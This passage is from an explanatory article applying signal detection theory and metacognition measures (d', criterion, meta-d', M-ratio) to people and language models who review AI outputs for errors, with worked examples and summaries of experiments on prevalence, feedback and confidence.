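| Reviewer B | 30 | 95 | 115 | 495 |
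| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Reject everything | 50 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

A low hit rate therefore need not mean poor skill. A reviewer who catches 12% of errors may be as able as one who catches 79%, and we need their false-alarm rates to tell. But with equal costs, even the best criterion lowers the total cost only from 50 units, for accepting everything unread, to 47, so this reviewer's skill is worth little there. Under the same conditions, a reviewer with a d' of 3 could catch 70% of errors while wrongly rejecting fewer than 1% of sound outputs.

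Few organisations know the cost of a miss precisely, but a rough figure is usually good enough. When a miss costs 20, A and B are each about half a standard deviation from the best criterion, yet their total costs are only about a tenth higher than the minimum. It can also help to work backwards from a reviewer's criterion to the cost ratio that would make it best. At 5% prevalence, A's criterion would be best if a miss cost roughly 40 times as much as a false alarm, and B's if it cost roughly 9 times as much. A manager may find it easier to say which ratio is closer to the truth than to name one from scratch.

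For reviewers who state probabilities, the rule is simpler. They should reject an output when their probability that it is flawed exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Rejecting an output is the better choice when the probability that it is flawed exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 50% when a miss (accepting a flawed output) is as bad as a false alarm (rejecting a sound one), and about 5% when a miss is 20 times as bad. In the second case, a reviewer can be right to reject an output that they think is 90% likely to be sound. The threshold doesn't depend on how common flawed outputs are, because a well-calibrated probability already takes that into account.

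Reviewers who also see warnings from an automated checker need one criterion for flagged outputs and another for the rest, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains. Using a single criterion would waste much of the checker's information. Suppose a checker flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones. If 5% of all outputs are flawed, about 17% of the flagged outputs are flawed, but only 1.3% of the others. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer's own impression is independent of the checker's errors, c* is −0.94 for flagged outputs and +0.87 for the rest.

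### Did skill change, or only the threshold?

When a company changes its instructions or software, its reviewers may start to catch more errors. Suppose B's hit rate rises from 60% to 75%. If the false-alarm rate also rises, from 10% to 20%, d' stays at about 1.5 and c falls from +0.51 to +0.08, so B has only become more willing to reject outputs. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, d' rises to 1.96, so B has become better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

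In the case where B improves, c also falls, to +0.30, even though B rejects sound outputs exactly as often as before. It falls because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when the curves move apart. It is therefore best to look at d' first and interpret a change in c only when d' is steady.

A rise in d' from 1.53 to 1.96 is also hard to detect. The 95% interval for the difference only just excludes zero with about 200 flawed and 200 sound outputs in each of the before and after tests. The standard error of c is half that of d', so a test can easily be large enough to detect a shift in threshold but too small to detect a change in skill. A significant change in c without one in d' therefore doesn't show that skill stayed the same.

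The design of AI assistance can move the threshold without changing accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the shift. In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, AI recommendations lowered people's threshold, but a design that helped them weigh hypotheses kept it about the same as without AI. Expertise in the subject did not prevent the shift.

Telling people to be more careful may not help. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes experiments in which 131 people classified images with advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate partway through. Those told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

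### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

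The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, is mostly a change in criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on it in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In that work, people said "target present" less readily as targets became rarer, so misses rose and false alarms usually fell, while d' changed little.

The best criterion shifts in the same direction. For a reviewer with a d' of 1.53, c* rises by 1.92 when prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, whatever the costs. So a reviewer who rejects less readily when errors are rare isn't necessarily making a mistake. The shift does harm when misses have serious consequences and the reviewer shifts further than the costs justify.

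Rare targets can also lead people to stop looking sooner. A reviewer who stops halfway through a long report will miss an error on the last page, whatever their criterion for rejecting. Reviewers who miss errors this way need a reason to keep reading.

When targets become rarer, feedback can change which way people's criterion moves. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. The share of blue dots fell without warning from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in the analysis became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more willing when they got none. d' hardly changed in either case.

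Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often, while people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less than before and compensate by saying it more. The effects of feedback can carry over, since people who first did a similar task with feedback stayed reluctant to say "blue" after the feedback stopped.

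Reviewers of AI output often never learn whether they were right, so the usual prevalence effect may be weaker for them or even reversed. Lyu and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which people judged scientific experiments without feedback and became more likely to call ambiguous ones unethical as clearly unethical ones became rarer. But Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the prevalence effect without reversing it.

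The effect has proved hard to remove. It persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, when they were filmed, and when they were shown the parts of an image they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms.

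*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In it, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials. The hit rate rose whether the extra trials came in a burst, with a T in half of them, or were spread out, with a T in every one. False alarms did not rise detectably, which suggests that the students searched better and did not just lower their threshold for reporting a T. However, false alarms were so rare throughout (about 1%) that a small shift in threshold would have been hard to see.

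In a later experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. The benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared among the known targets. Eye tracking suggested that the known targets directed attention to items that resembled them. If this applies to AI output, planting wrong dates will help reviewers find wrong dates but do little to help them notice missing caveats. Known targets may also do no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study of cancer screening, found that inserting known targets did not improve on double screening.

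### A field experiment on rare blood cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback could change the threshold in real work. They used DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants tried to spot blasts, which are cancerous, in images of white blood cells.

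A third of the images came with feedback and determined the prizes. The other two thirds were the "production" images, which had no feedback. In every condition, 20% of the production images showed blasts. The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback images at either 20% (unbalanced) or 50% (balanced). They also had some participants answer yes or no and others give a probability.

With unbalanced feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the production images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the normal cells. With balanced feedback, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer together, as expected from a change in threshold. People had learned from the feedback how common blasts were and applied that expectation to images where blasts were rarer.

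The rates with unbalanced feedback correspond to a d' of roughly 1.5 and a c of roughly +0.4. At 20% prevalence, someone with that d' would maximise accuracy with a c* of about +0.9, and would miss 58% of the blasts. The participants were therefore less reluctant to report blasts than they would have been if they had maximised accuracy. Their high miss rate is still a problem because missing a cancerous cell is worse than a false alarm, and a prize for accuracy treats the two errors as equal.

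This also explains an odd result. Epping and colleagues adjusted each participant's probabilities using the images with known answers. They fitted a straight line to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here β shifts all the probabilities up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. This β is unrelated to the threshold β*. After the adjustment, individuals in the unbalanced condition missed about 60% of the blasts, with 3% false alarms. Epping and colleagues say that recalibration seemed to make the prevalence effect more extreme. But they counted an image as a blast only if its probability was above 50%, which is the best cutoff when both mistakes are equally bad, and a lower cutoff would have caught more blasts. Better-calibrated probabilities brought the miss rate close to the 58% that the theory predicts.

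Pooling several people's answers can reduce mistakes, but it doesn't correct a bias they share. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same kind of images, students missed 51% of the blasts when only 10% of the cells were blasts. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because a majority tends to be wrong when each member is wrong more than half the time.

In the field experiment, averaging nine recalibrated probabilities per image still left about 55% of the blasts below the 50% cutoff. The averages were systematically too low. Among images with a pooled probability between 29% and 43%, about 75% were blasts. Epping and colleagues then also recalibrated the pooled probabilities, and misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Pooling yes-or-no answers left 28% of the blasts undetected.

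Those final rates correspond to a d' of about 3.2, roughly twice that of an individual. The gain came from pooling, which improved the order of the images from least to most suspicious. The last correction cannot have produced it, because it moved the cutoff to a better place without changing that order.

Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance with one set of known items, at the same prevalence as normal work, and giving feedback on a separate set, at whatever prevalence produces the desired threshold. They tested only two levels of feedback prevalence on one kind of image, so the best mix for other work is unknown.

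### How the display affects error detection

In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) asked 187 people, mostly students, to compare five CVs with the information an AI had supposedly extracted from them. The AI got either 5 or 20 of 50 items wrong. Some participants saw coloured lines connecting each item to its source in the CV, along with how certain the AI was. Some saw all the items at once, while others saw four to six at a time.

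Participants caught 93.8% of the errors when errors were common and 87.7% when they were rare. The coloured links and certainty scores raised the average hit rate from 88.1% to 93.2%. Showing a few items at a time made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare. In that case, the hit rate was 90.6% with it and 84.4% without it.

Braun and colleagues based their hypotheses on signal detection theory but scored only hits, so their results can't separate skill from threshold. A small change in false alarms could account for the differences in hits. If participants wrongly marked 2% of the correct items when errors were rare and 4.7% when errors were common, d' would be the same in both groups. Both rates amount to about one correct item per person, because the group with more errors had fewer correct items to judge. The prevalence effect would produce this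 kind of shift.

The coloured links probably improved skill by making it easier to compare each item with its source. But the certainty scores revealed some of the answers, because the display showed low certainty only for wrong items. A real AI sometimes assigns high certainty to wrong items, so the benefit at work could be smaller.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), a longer account of this research, covers two online experiments and reports that information people received before checking also affected how well they detected errors.

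### When AI reviewers read more detailed accounts

In their restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the way a system presents its work also affects AI reviewers. A detailed account of careful checking, for example, might make a reviewer too trusting. Five language models judged recommendations in 19 tasks, each with one correct and one flawed version, giving 4,551 usable judgements.

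The four levels of detail were no account, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every requirement, and a walkthrough that also included a claim to have double-checked the requirement that the flawed version violated. The evidence was a set of short customer reviews, which were labeled by restaurant in half the conditions.

Without labels, the models' combined results were as follows.

| Account of the checking | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
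|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The models caught nearly every error, even when the account included a false claim that the error had been checked for, and in 98% of those cases they named the right problem. But they rejected many more correct recommendations when given an account. The effect was largest in qwen3-next-80b, whose false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the fullest one. The rate rose much less in two versions of Claude Opus, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

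With the fullest account, labelling the reviews cut the false alarm rate from 96% to 65% for qwen3-next-80b and from 58% to 30% for gemma-3-27b. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons models gave for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared with labels. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the model treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it. Even with labels, more detailed accounts increased the false alarm rate in three of the five models.

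Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the models' criterion, not their sensitivity, because d' stayed steady. But the estimate of d' is uncertain because the hit rate is so close to 100%. When the models saw the walkthrough, they caught all of the roughly 285 errors, which gives a d' of 2.66 after the correction for extreme rates. If they had caught every error in a set of 57, d' would be about 2.1, and in a set of 2,850 it would be about 3.3.

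Results for individual models are even less certain. For example, qwen3-next-80b may not have lost as much skill as its published rates and criteria imply. They put its d' at about 2.2 with no account and 0.7 with the fullest one, but the model caught every error in both conditions, so its true hit rate could be higher than the correction assumes. For d' to have stayed at 2.2, the model would have to miss only about one error in 20,000 with the fullest account, and 57 flawed recommendations per condition are too few to distinguish that rate from one in 100. The test would have settled the question if it had used errors hard enough that the models sometimes missed them.

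If half of the recommendations are flawed, the walkthrough prevents 7 misses per 1,000 recommendations but adds 105 false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that it is therefore worth having only when a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5% were flawed, and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 285 times as harmful.

The experiment has other limits. The review that exposed the error was always visible, so the experiment didn't test whether a persuasive account can hide an error that takes effort to find. No people did the same tasks, and human reviewers might react differently. All 19 tasks were about restaurants, and the two models that changed least came from the same developer.

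Some models were less confident when they wrongly rejected a recommendation than when they correctly accepted one. The difference was 13.7 points out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 points for minimax-m2.5. But confidence was a poor guide to the false alarms of qwen3-next-80b, which produced 294 of the 934, because its confidence hardly differed between the two cases.

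## Measuring whether a reviewer's confidence tracks being right

The gap between a reviewer's average confidence on right and wrong decisions roughly measures metacognitive sensitivity. But it also depends on how widely the reviewer spreads their ratings, and it grows when the task gets easier. Better measures treat the confidence rating as a second detection task, in which the reviewer tries to tell their own right decisions from their wrong ones.

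### Collecting the ratings

Reviewers should rate their confidence before they get any feedback. Neither one overall rating nor a questionnaire can replace ratings of individual decisions. Fleming and Lau give the example of people rating their own memory from 1 to 10. Someone whose rating is too high may be reluctant to admit to a poor memory or unable to tell when it fails, and a single number can't separate the two. As for questionnaires, *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports that people's descriptions of how well they monitor their own thinking do not track how well they do it on actual tasks.

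*Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021) used a six-point confidence scale from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("I am certain"). Percentages can also be checked for calibration. A floor of 50% makes sense when there are two possible answers and both mistakes are equally bad, since anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch. It makes less sense when misses are much worse than false alarms, because a reviewer may then sensibly reject an output they think is probably sound. It is then better to ask how likely the output is to be flawed, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

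### The second-order table

Suppose Reviewers C and D each get 150 of 200 decisions right, and rate their confidence in each as high or low.

| | C, high | C, low | D, high | D, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions (150) | 120 | 30 | 147 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions (50) | 20 | 30 | 49 | 1 |

The second-order hit rate, H₂, is the share of right decisions that the reviewer makes with high confidence. The second-order false-alarm rate, F₂, is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer makes with high confidence. For C, H₂ is 120/150 = 0.80 and F₂ is 20/50 = 0.40. For D, both are 0.98.

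C is right in 86% of high-confidence decisions but only half of low-confidence ones. Rechecking C's 60 low-confidence decisions would therefore cover 30 of C's 50 mistakes. D is right 75% of the time at both confidence levels, so D's confidence doesn't help in finding mistakes.

Fleming and Lau advise against calculating z(H₂) − z(F₂), a second-order version of d', because if the curves for sound and flawed outputs are normal and equally wide, the curves for right and wrong decisions are neither normal nor equally wide. They also warn against simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, which can change when a person merely becomes more confident about everything.

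### The second-order ROC curve

A second-order ROC curve plots H₂ against F₂, and the area under it measures metacognitive sensitivity. With only two levels of confidence, the curve has a single point, joined by straight lines to the corners of the plot, and the area is

$$\text{Area} = \frac{1 + H_2 - F_2}{2}$$

This gives C an area of 0.70 and D an area of 0.50. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so D's confidence ratings are no better than chance at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

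A confidence scale with more levels gives more points on the curve. If C had used a four-point scale, the analyst would lower the cutoff for high confidence one level at a time, as for an ordinary ROC curve.

| Confidence | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | H₂ (this level or higher) | F₂ (this level or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 50 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
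| 1 | 10 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Joining these points gives an area of 0.74, which is higher than 0.70 because the finer scale breaks some of the ties. Reviewers whose areas will be compared should therefore all use the same scale.

The area is also uncertain, mainly because C made only 50 mistakes. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at about 0.67 to 0.81. If a better reviewer made 10 mistakes in 200 decisions and had the same area, the interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.87. Good reviewers are harder to assess because they make few mistakes to compare with their correct decisions.

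A more serious problem is that the area rises with skill at the task. Most of a skilled reviewer's mistakes involve outputs that look borderline, where anyone would be unsure, while most of their right decisions are about outputs that look clearly sound or clearly flawed. If a reviewer had a neutral criterion and their confidence perfectly followed how far each output is from the borderline, their area would be about 0.66 with a d' of 1 and 0.80 with a d' of 2. An area of 0.70 would therefore be excellent for someone with a d' of 1 and mediocre for someone with a d' of 2.

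### Perfect calibration with no metacognitive sensitivity

Suppose D's "high" means 95% and "low" means 60%. D is right only 75% of the time, so D is badly overconfident. D learns this in a training course and then states 75% for every decision. The Brier score and its parts, for the event "my decision is right", change as follows.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
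| D before the course (95% or 60%) | 0.040 | 0 | 0.227 |
| D after the course (always 75%) | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| C, stating 86% or 50% | 0 | 0.027 | 0.161 |

D's calibration is now perfect, and the Brier score has improved by 0.040, which is more than the remaining difference between D and C. But D's confidence is the same for right and wrong decisions, so the area is still 0.50, and the course hasn't helped anyone choose which of D's decisions to recheck. D's stated confidence does now match how often D is right, which would help a manager decide whether to rely on D at all.

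The opposite can happen too. Fleming and Lau describe someone who answers 60% of questions correctly, and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person is very overconfident, but you could identify every mistake from their ratings.

### Meta-d' and M-ratio

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced meta-d' to measure metacognitive sensitivity without the influence of task skill and response bias. It builds on signal detection theory, which predicts what a person's confidence ratings should look like given their d' and criterion.

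In the model, the reviewer rates their confidence by using further cutoffs on the same scale as the criterion, c. A rejection gets high confidence if the output looks flawed enough to be above a second, higher cutoff, k, and an acceptance gets high confidence if the output is far enough below c. For rejections, the predicted second-order rates are

$$H_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(k - d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c - d'/2)}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(k + d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c + d'/2)}$$

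where Φ(u) is the share of a normal curve that lies below u. The denominators are the ordinary hit and false-alarm rates, and the numerators are the shares of flawed and sound outputs that the reviewer rejects with high confidence.

Suppose C's test had 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, that C got 75 of each right, and that C's confidence followed the same pattern for rejections and acceptances. Then d' is 1.35 and c is 0. To match C's F₂ of 0.40, k has to be 0.61. The formula then gives an H₂ of 0.70, but C's was 0.80, so C's confidence was more informative than expected from a d' of 1.35. To find meta-d', we try other values of d', each time choosing k so that F₂ stays at 0.40.

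| d' of the ideal reviewer | Predicted H₂ when F₂ is 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 1.93 | 0.80 |
| 2.50 | 0.87 |

The value that reproduces C's ratings is 1.93, so this is C's meta-d'. D's ratings fit a meta-d' of 0.

Real data rarely fit so neatly. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, describe the full procedure. The analyst first calculates d' and c from the decisions alone. A computer then searches for the meta-d' and the confidence cutoffs that make the observed ratings most probable, by maximising

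$$\ln L = \sum n \ln P$$

Here n is the number of times the reviewer gave a certain rating after a certain kind of decision (a hit, miss, false alarm or correct acceptance), and P is the probability the model gives to that rating after that kind of decision. The search keeps the ratio of the criterion, c, to d' fixed at the reviewer's own value, because the same c would divide the two curves in a very different place if they moved apart or together. Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* provides free MATLAB and Python programs that need only the counts to run this procedure.

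M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', and many researchers call it metacognitive efficiency. If it is 1, the reviewer's confidence is as informative as we would expect from their decisions. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence.

Maniscalco and Lau illustrate such a loss with ten million simulated decisions. The simulated observer had a d' of 2 but based its confidence on a noisier copy of the impression it had used to decide. With extra noise of standard deviation 1, meta-d' was 1.07. A low M-ratio isn't enough to identify the cause, because an observer whose confidence cutoffs drifted from one decision to the next could produce the same result.

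Which number is more useful depends on the purpose. Two reviewers with a meta-d' of 1 have equally informative confidence, so a manager can rely equally on their doubts. If one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2, the second is better at the job but makes worse use of what they know when rating their confidence, and may have more to gain from training in how to rate it.

### Confidence in rejections and acceptances

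An organisation can also run the fit separately for rejections and acceptances. Every miss is an acceptance, so an organisation that wants to find missed errors needs reviewers' confidence to be informative when they accept. *I know that I know* suggests that confidence is less informative in that case. People were more confident when they rightly said "yes" than when they wrongly did, but slightly less confident when they rightly said "no" than when they wrongly did. If reviewers behave the same way, their overall score could be good even though their confidence gave no warning of misses.

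A difference between the two halves is hard to interpret, though. Maniscalco and Lau show that it can also arise when the curves for the two kinds of item have different widths, even if the person's metacognition is equally good for both. This is a real possibility for AI output, because the curve for flawed outputs may well be wider. Confidence ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. Maniscalco recommends assuming equal widths unless there is an ROC curve made by varying the prevalence or the payoffs rather than from confidence ratings.

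### Mixed difficulty can inflate the scores

C's M-ratio is 1.93/1.35, or 1.43. Ratios above 1 are possible because people can learn something after they decide. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) mentions two sources, hunches and further thought about something just seen. A reviewer who accepts a summary and then feels uneasy about one of its figures has information they didn't use in the decision.

But a ratio above 1 can also come from a test that mixes easy and hard items. Suppose Reviewer E judges 90 of 100 short outputs correctly and 60 of 100 long ones, and is highly confident about every short output and unsure about every long one. H₂ is 90/150 = 0.60 and F₂ is 10/50 = 0.20, so the area is 0.70, the same as C's. If E's decisions are as evenly balanced as C's, meta-d' is about 1.7 and M-ratio is about 1.3.

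Yet both among the short outputs and among the long ones, E's confidence is the same for right and wrong decisions. E knows which type of output is harder, which is useful, but the organisation could get the same benefit by sending every long output to a second reviewer without asking E anything. To find out whether E's confidence adds something, the analyst should calculate the measures separately for each type.

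AI outputs vary a lot in difficulty, so most review tests will have this problem to some extent. To avoid it, Rahnev recommends testing at a single level of difficulty where possible. He also warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means a loss of information, or that one above 1 means a gain.

### Small samples and hierarchical estimation

Estimating meta-d' takes a lot of data. With a four-point confidence scale, the model has seven parameters: meta-d', three cutoffs for rejections and three for acceptances. C's 50 wrong decisions are spread over eight combinations of rating and response, an average of about six in each.

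The estimate is most fragile when a reviewer nearly always gives the same rating. If D had been unsure about one more wrong decision, F₂ would have fallen from 0.98 to 0.96 and the area would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.51. But meta-d', fitted to rejections and acceptances together, would have jumped from 0 to almost 0.9. Rahnev excluded people who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable, and this rule would have excluded D.

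M-ratio is also unreliable when d' is low, because it divides by a number close to zero. Suppose a reviewer's true d' is 0.3 and their true meta-d' is 0.24, for a true ratio of 0.8. On a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, the standard error of d' is about 0.18. The measured d' could easily be 0.12, which would make the ratio 2, or 0.48, which would make it 0.5. Rahnev suggests choosing tasks on which d' is above 1. Reviewers who can barely detect errors need a different kind of help first anyway.

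Some combinations of rating and response may never occur, such as a wrong rejection with the highest confidence. Analysts often add a small amount to every count to deal with this, but Fleming notes that this can bias the results when there are few trials. He instead proposes a hierarchical model, which assumes that reviewers' M-ratios vary around a group average and estimates the average, the spread and each reviewer's M-ratio together. The model also gives a range of plausible values for the group average.

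This pulls uncertain individual scores towards the group average. As a rough illustration, suppose M-ratios in a team average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one reviewer's own data give an estimate of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.4. The weight on the reviewer's own data is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.4²), or 20%, so the combined estimate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. With four times as much data, the standard error would be 0.2, the weight would be 50% and the combined estimate would be 1.1.

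This works well for comparing groups, such as trained and untrained reviewers, when each person has taken only a short test. In Fleming's simulations, it did better than the older fitting methods when data were limited. It can't make up for a lack of data on any one person.

Said and colleagues asked 354 people to read short summaries of scientific evidence, decide which side of a debate each one supported, and rate their confidence. Each person judged only eight texts on nanotechnology and four on climate change. With hierarchical fitting, the average meta-d' was 1.40 for nanotechnology, where d' was 1.64, and 1.07 for climate change, where d' was 1.52. Dividing the average meta-d' by the average d' gives ratios of about 0.85 and 0.70. These ratios are plausible for the group, but four texts are far too few to judge one person's metacognition, so the researchers' division of participants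 into high and low scorers is less trustworthy than their averages.

### How valid and reliable the measures are

Researchers had mostly assumed these measures worked as intended. Rahnev tested 17 of them on six existing datasets in which people made simple visual judgements and rated their confidence.

To test validity, he lowered confidence by one point on some right decisions and raised it by one point on some wrong ones, which should reduce any valid measure of metacognitive ability. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, the average meta-d' dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. Most of the measures were about equally sensitive to these changes.

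He then checked whether the measures changed with things they shouldn't depend on, such as task difficulty. When the task became easier, meta-d' and the second-order area both rose by more than two standard deviations, so neither is a fair way to compare reviewers who differ in skill. M-ratio slightly overcorrected, falling by 0.18 standard deviations. Subtracting d' from meta-d', which some researchers do to avoid dividing by a small number, overcorrected by 0.58.

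When Rahnev recoded the ratings to create a general tendency towards high confidence, the area rose by about 0.5 standard deviations and M-ratio by about 0.3. Fleming and Lau had described the area as free of this bias in theory, but that seems not to hold exactly in practice. A training course that only made reviewers more confident could therefore produce a small apparent gain in metacognitive sensitivity. Response bias had no clear effect on any measure, but that test used data from only ten people.

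The results on reliability are less encouraging. Rahnev measured how well scores agreed between two halves of the same data and between different days, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Decisions per score | Two halves, average of all measures | Different days, M-ratio | Different days, difference in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
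| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

With 100 decisions or more, scores from the two halves agreed well, but M-ratios from different days agreed poorly even with 400. The simple difference in mean confidence looks much more stable, but this may be because it depends on task skill, which is itself stable (agreement between days for d' was 0.84 with 400 decisions).

An organisation therefore shouldn't use one day's M-ratio to decide which of its reviewers judges their own work best. Low reliability of this kind is less of a problem when comparing averages before and after training, because that comparison depends less on differences between individuals.

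M-ratios could be less reliable in review tests. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, an earlier analysis of many experiments, found that M-ratios from two halves of the data correlated at only about 0.7, even with 400 to 600 trials in each half. Rahnev thinks this is because many of those experiments mixed different conditions, as most review tests would. However, his result for different days comes from a single dataset of 70 people, and all his data come from visual tasks that take a few seconds.

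Rahnev recommends at least 100 decisions per person for comparing conditions and ideally 400 for comparing people. He still considers M-ratio a good default because no alternative was clearly better, but he advises researchers to report several measures. Collecting 400 decisions with known answers per reviewer could take weeks, so a review team will often be able to estimate only group averages.

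### Judging faces with human or AI guidance

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, measured meta-d' in people receiving advice. Their 295 participants saw 80 faces, half photographs of real people and half synthetic, and judged whether each was real. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for others. The guidance was wrong half the time, and the researchers didn't tell participants this. After each face, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

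The source of the guidance made little difference. Participants classified 67% of the faces correctly with human guidance and 66% with AI guidance. Average d' was 0.94 with human guidance and 0.87 with AI guidance. Average meta-d' was 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.18) with human guidance and 0.13 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18) with AI guidance.

The d' published by Pearson and colleagues measures how well participants told good guidance from bad, and the negative c (−0.28 overall) means they leaned towards following the guidance. Pearson and colleagues instead describe d' as measuring how well people told real faces from synthetic ones, and c as measuring whether they leaned towards answering "real". But they counted a correct answer as a hit when the guidance was right and as a correct rejection when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so a correct answer meant following the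 guidance when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

This makes the study more relevant to reviewing AI output. Participants rejected about 57% of the wrong guidance and 24% of the right guidance. If an error in the guidance is treated as the signal, these are the hit and false-alarm rates. They give a d' of about 0.9 and a c of about +0.3, so participants were somewhat reluctant to reject.

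Dividing the average meta-d' by the average d' gives ratios of about 0.10 for human guidance and 0.15 for AI guidance. For someone with a neutral criterion, a meta-d' of about 0.1 corresponds to a second-order area of about 0.52, compared with about 0.65 if their confidence were as informative as a d' of 0.9 allows. By these figures, taken at face value, participants' confidence was almost useless for finding their mistakes, although they had some ability to judge the faces and the guidance.

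Pearson and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that participants could reflect on their judgements effectively. They point out that both meta-d' values were above zero and that accuracy rose with confidence. But a value above zero shows only that confidence carried some information about whether an answer was right. The rise in accuracy is also weak evidence, because it pools many people's answers. If the better judges of faces were more confident about everything, accuracy would rise with confidence across the group even if none of them could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

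There are also reasons to doubt the low values. Pearson and colleagues do not say how they fitted meta-d', and the result can depend on the method. Each participant made only 80 decisions and got about 27 wrong, so individual estimates would be very noisy. If the researchers defined the two kinds of item differently for meta-d' than for d', dividing one by the other would be meaningless. The values are much lower than those of Said and colleagues, whose participants judged even fewer items, but the tasks were so different that we can't tell from this comparison which figures are unusual.

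The study also cannot show that guidance made people's metacognition worse, because every participant received guidance and the comparison with people working alone, based on data from an earlier study, covered only accuracy. Guidance could well have this effect, since people may feel surer of an answer when the guidance agrees with it, which would raise their confidence in their mistakes whenever the guidance was wrong. Testing this would require a group that rated its confidence without guidance.

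Human and AI guidance could have different effects despite their similar results. The intervals are wide compared with the values, so one true value could be twice the other. Because the guidance was right only half the time, the results may not apply to people who work with an AI that is usually right.

### Confidence ratings from AI reviewers

Researchers can apply the same measures to AI reviewers, which can judge thousands of test items and so avoid the problem of small samples. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d' and M-ratio wherever possible, but acknowledges that M-ratio is not fully independent of task skill. It also notes that if a model's M-ratio differs between tasks, results from one task don't generalise to another. A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy when it checks code may need a separate test before anyone relies on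 its confidence when it checks medical summaries.

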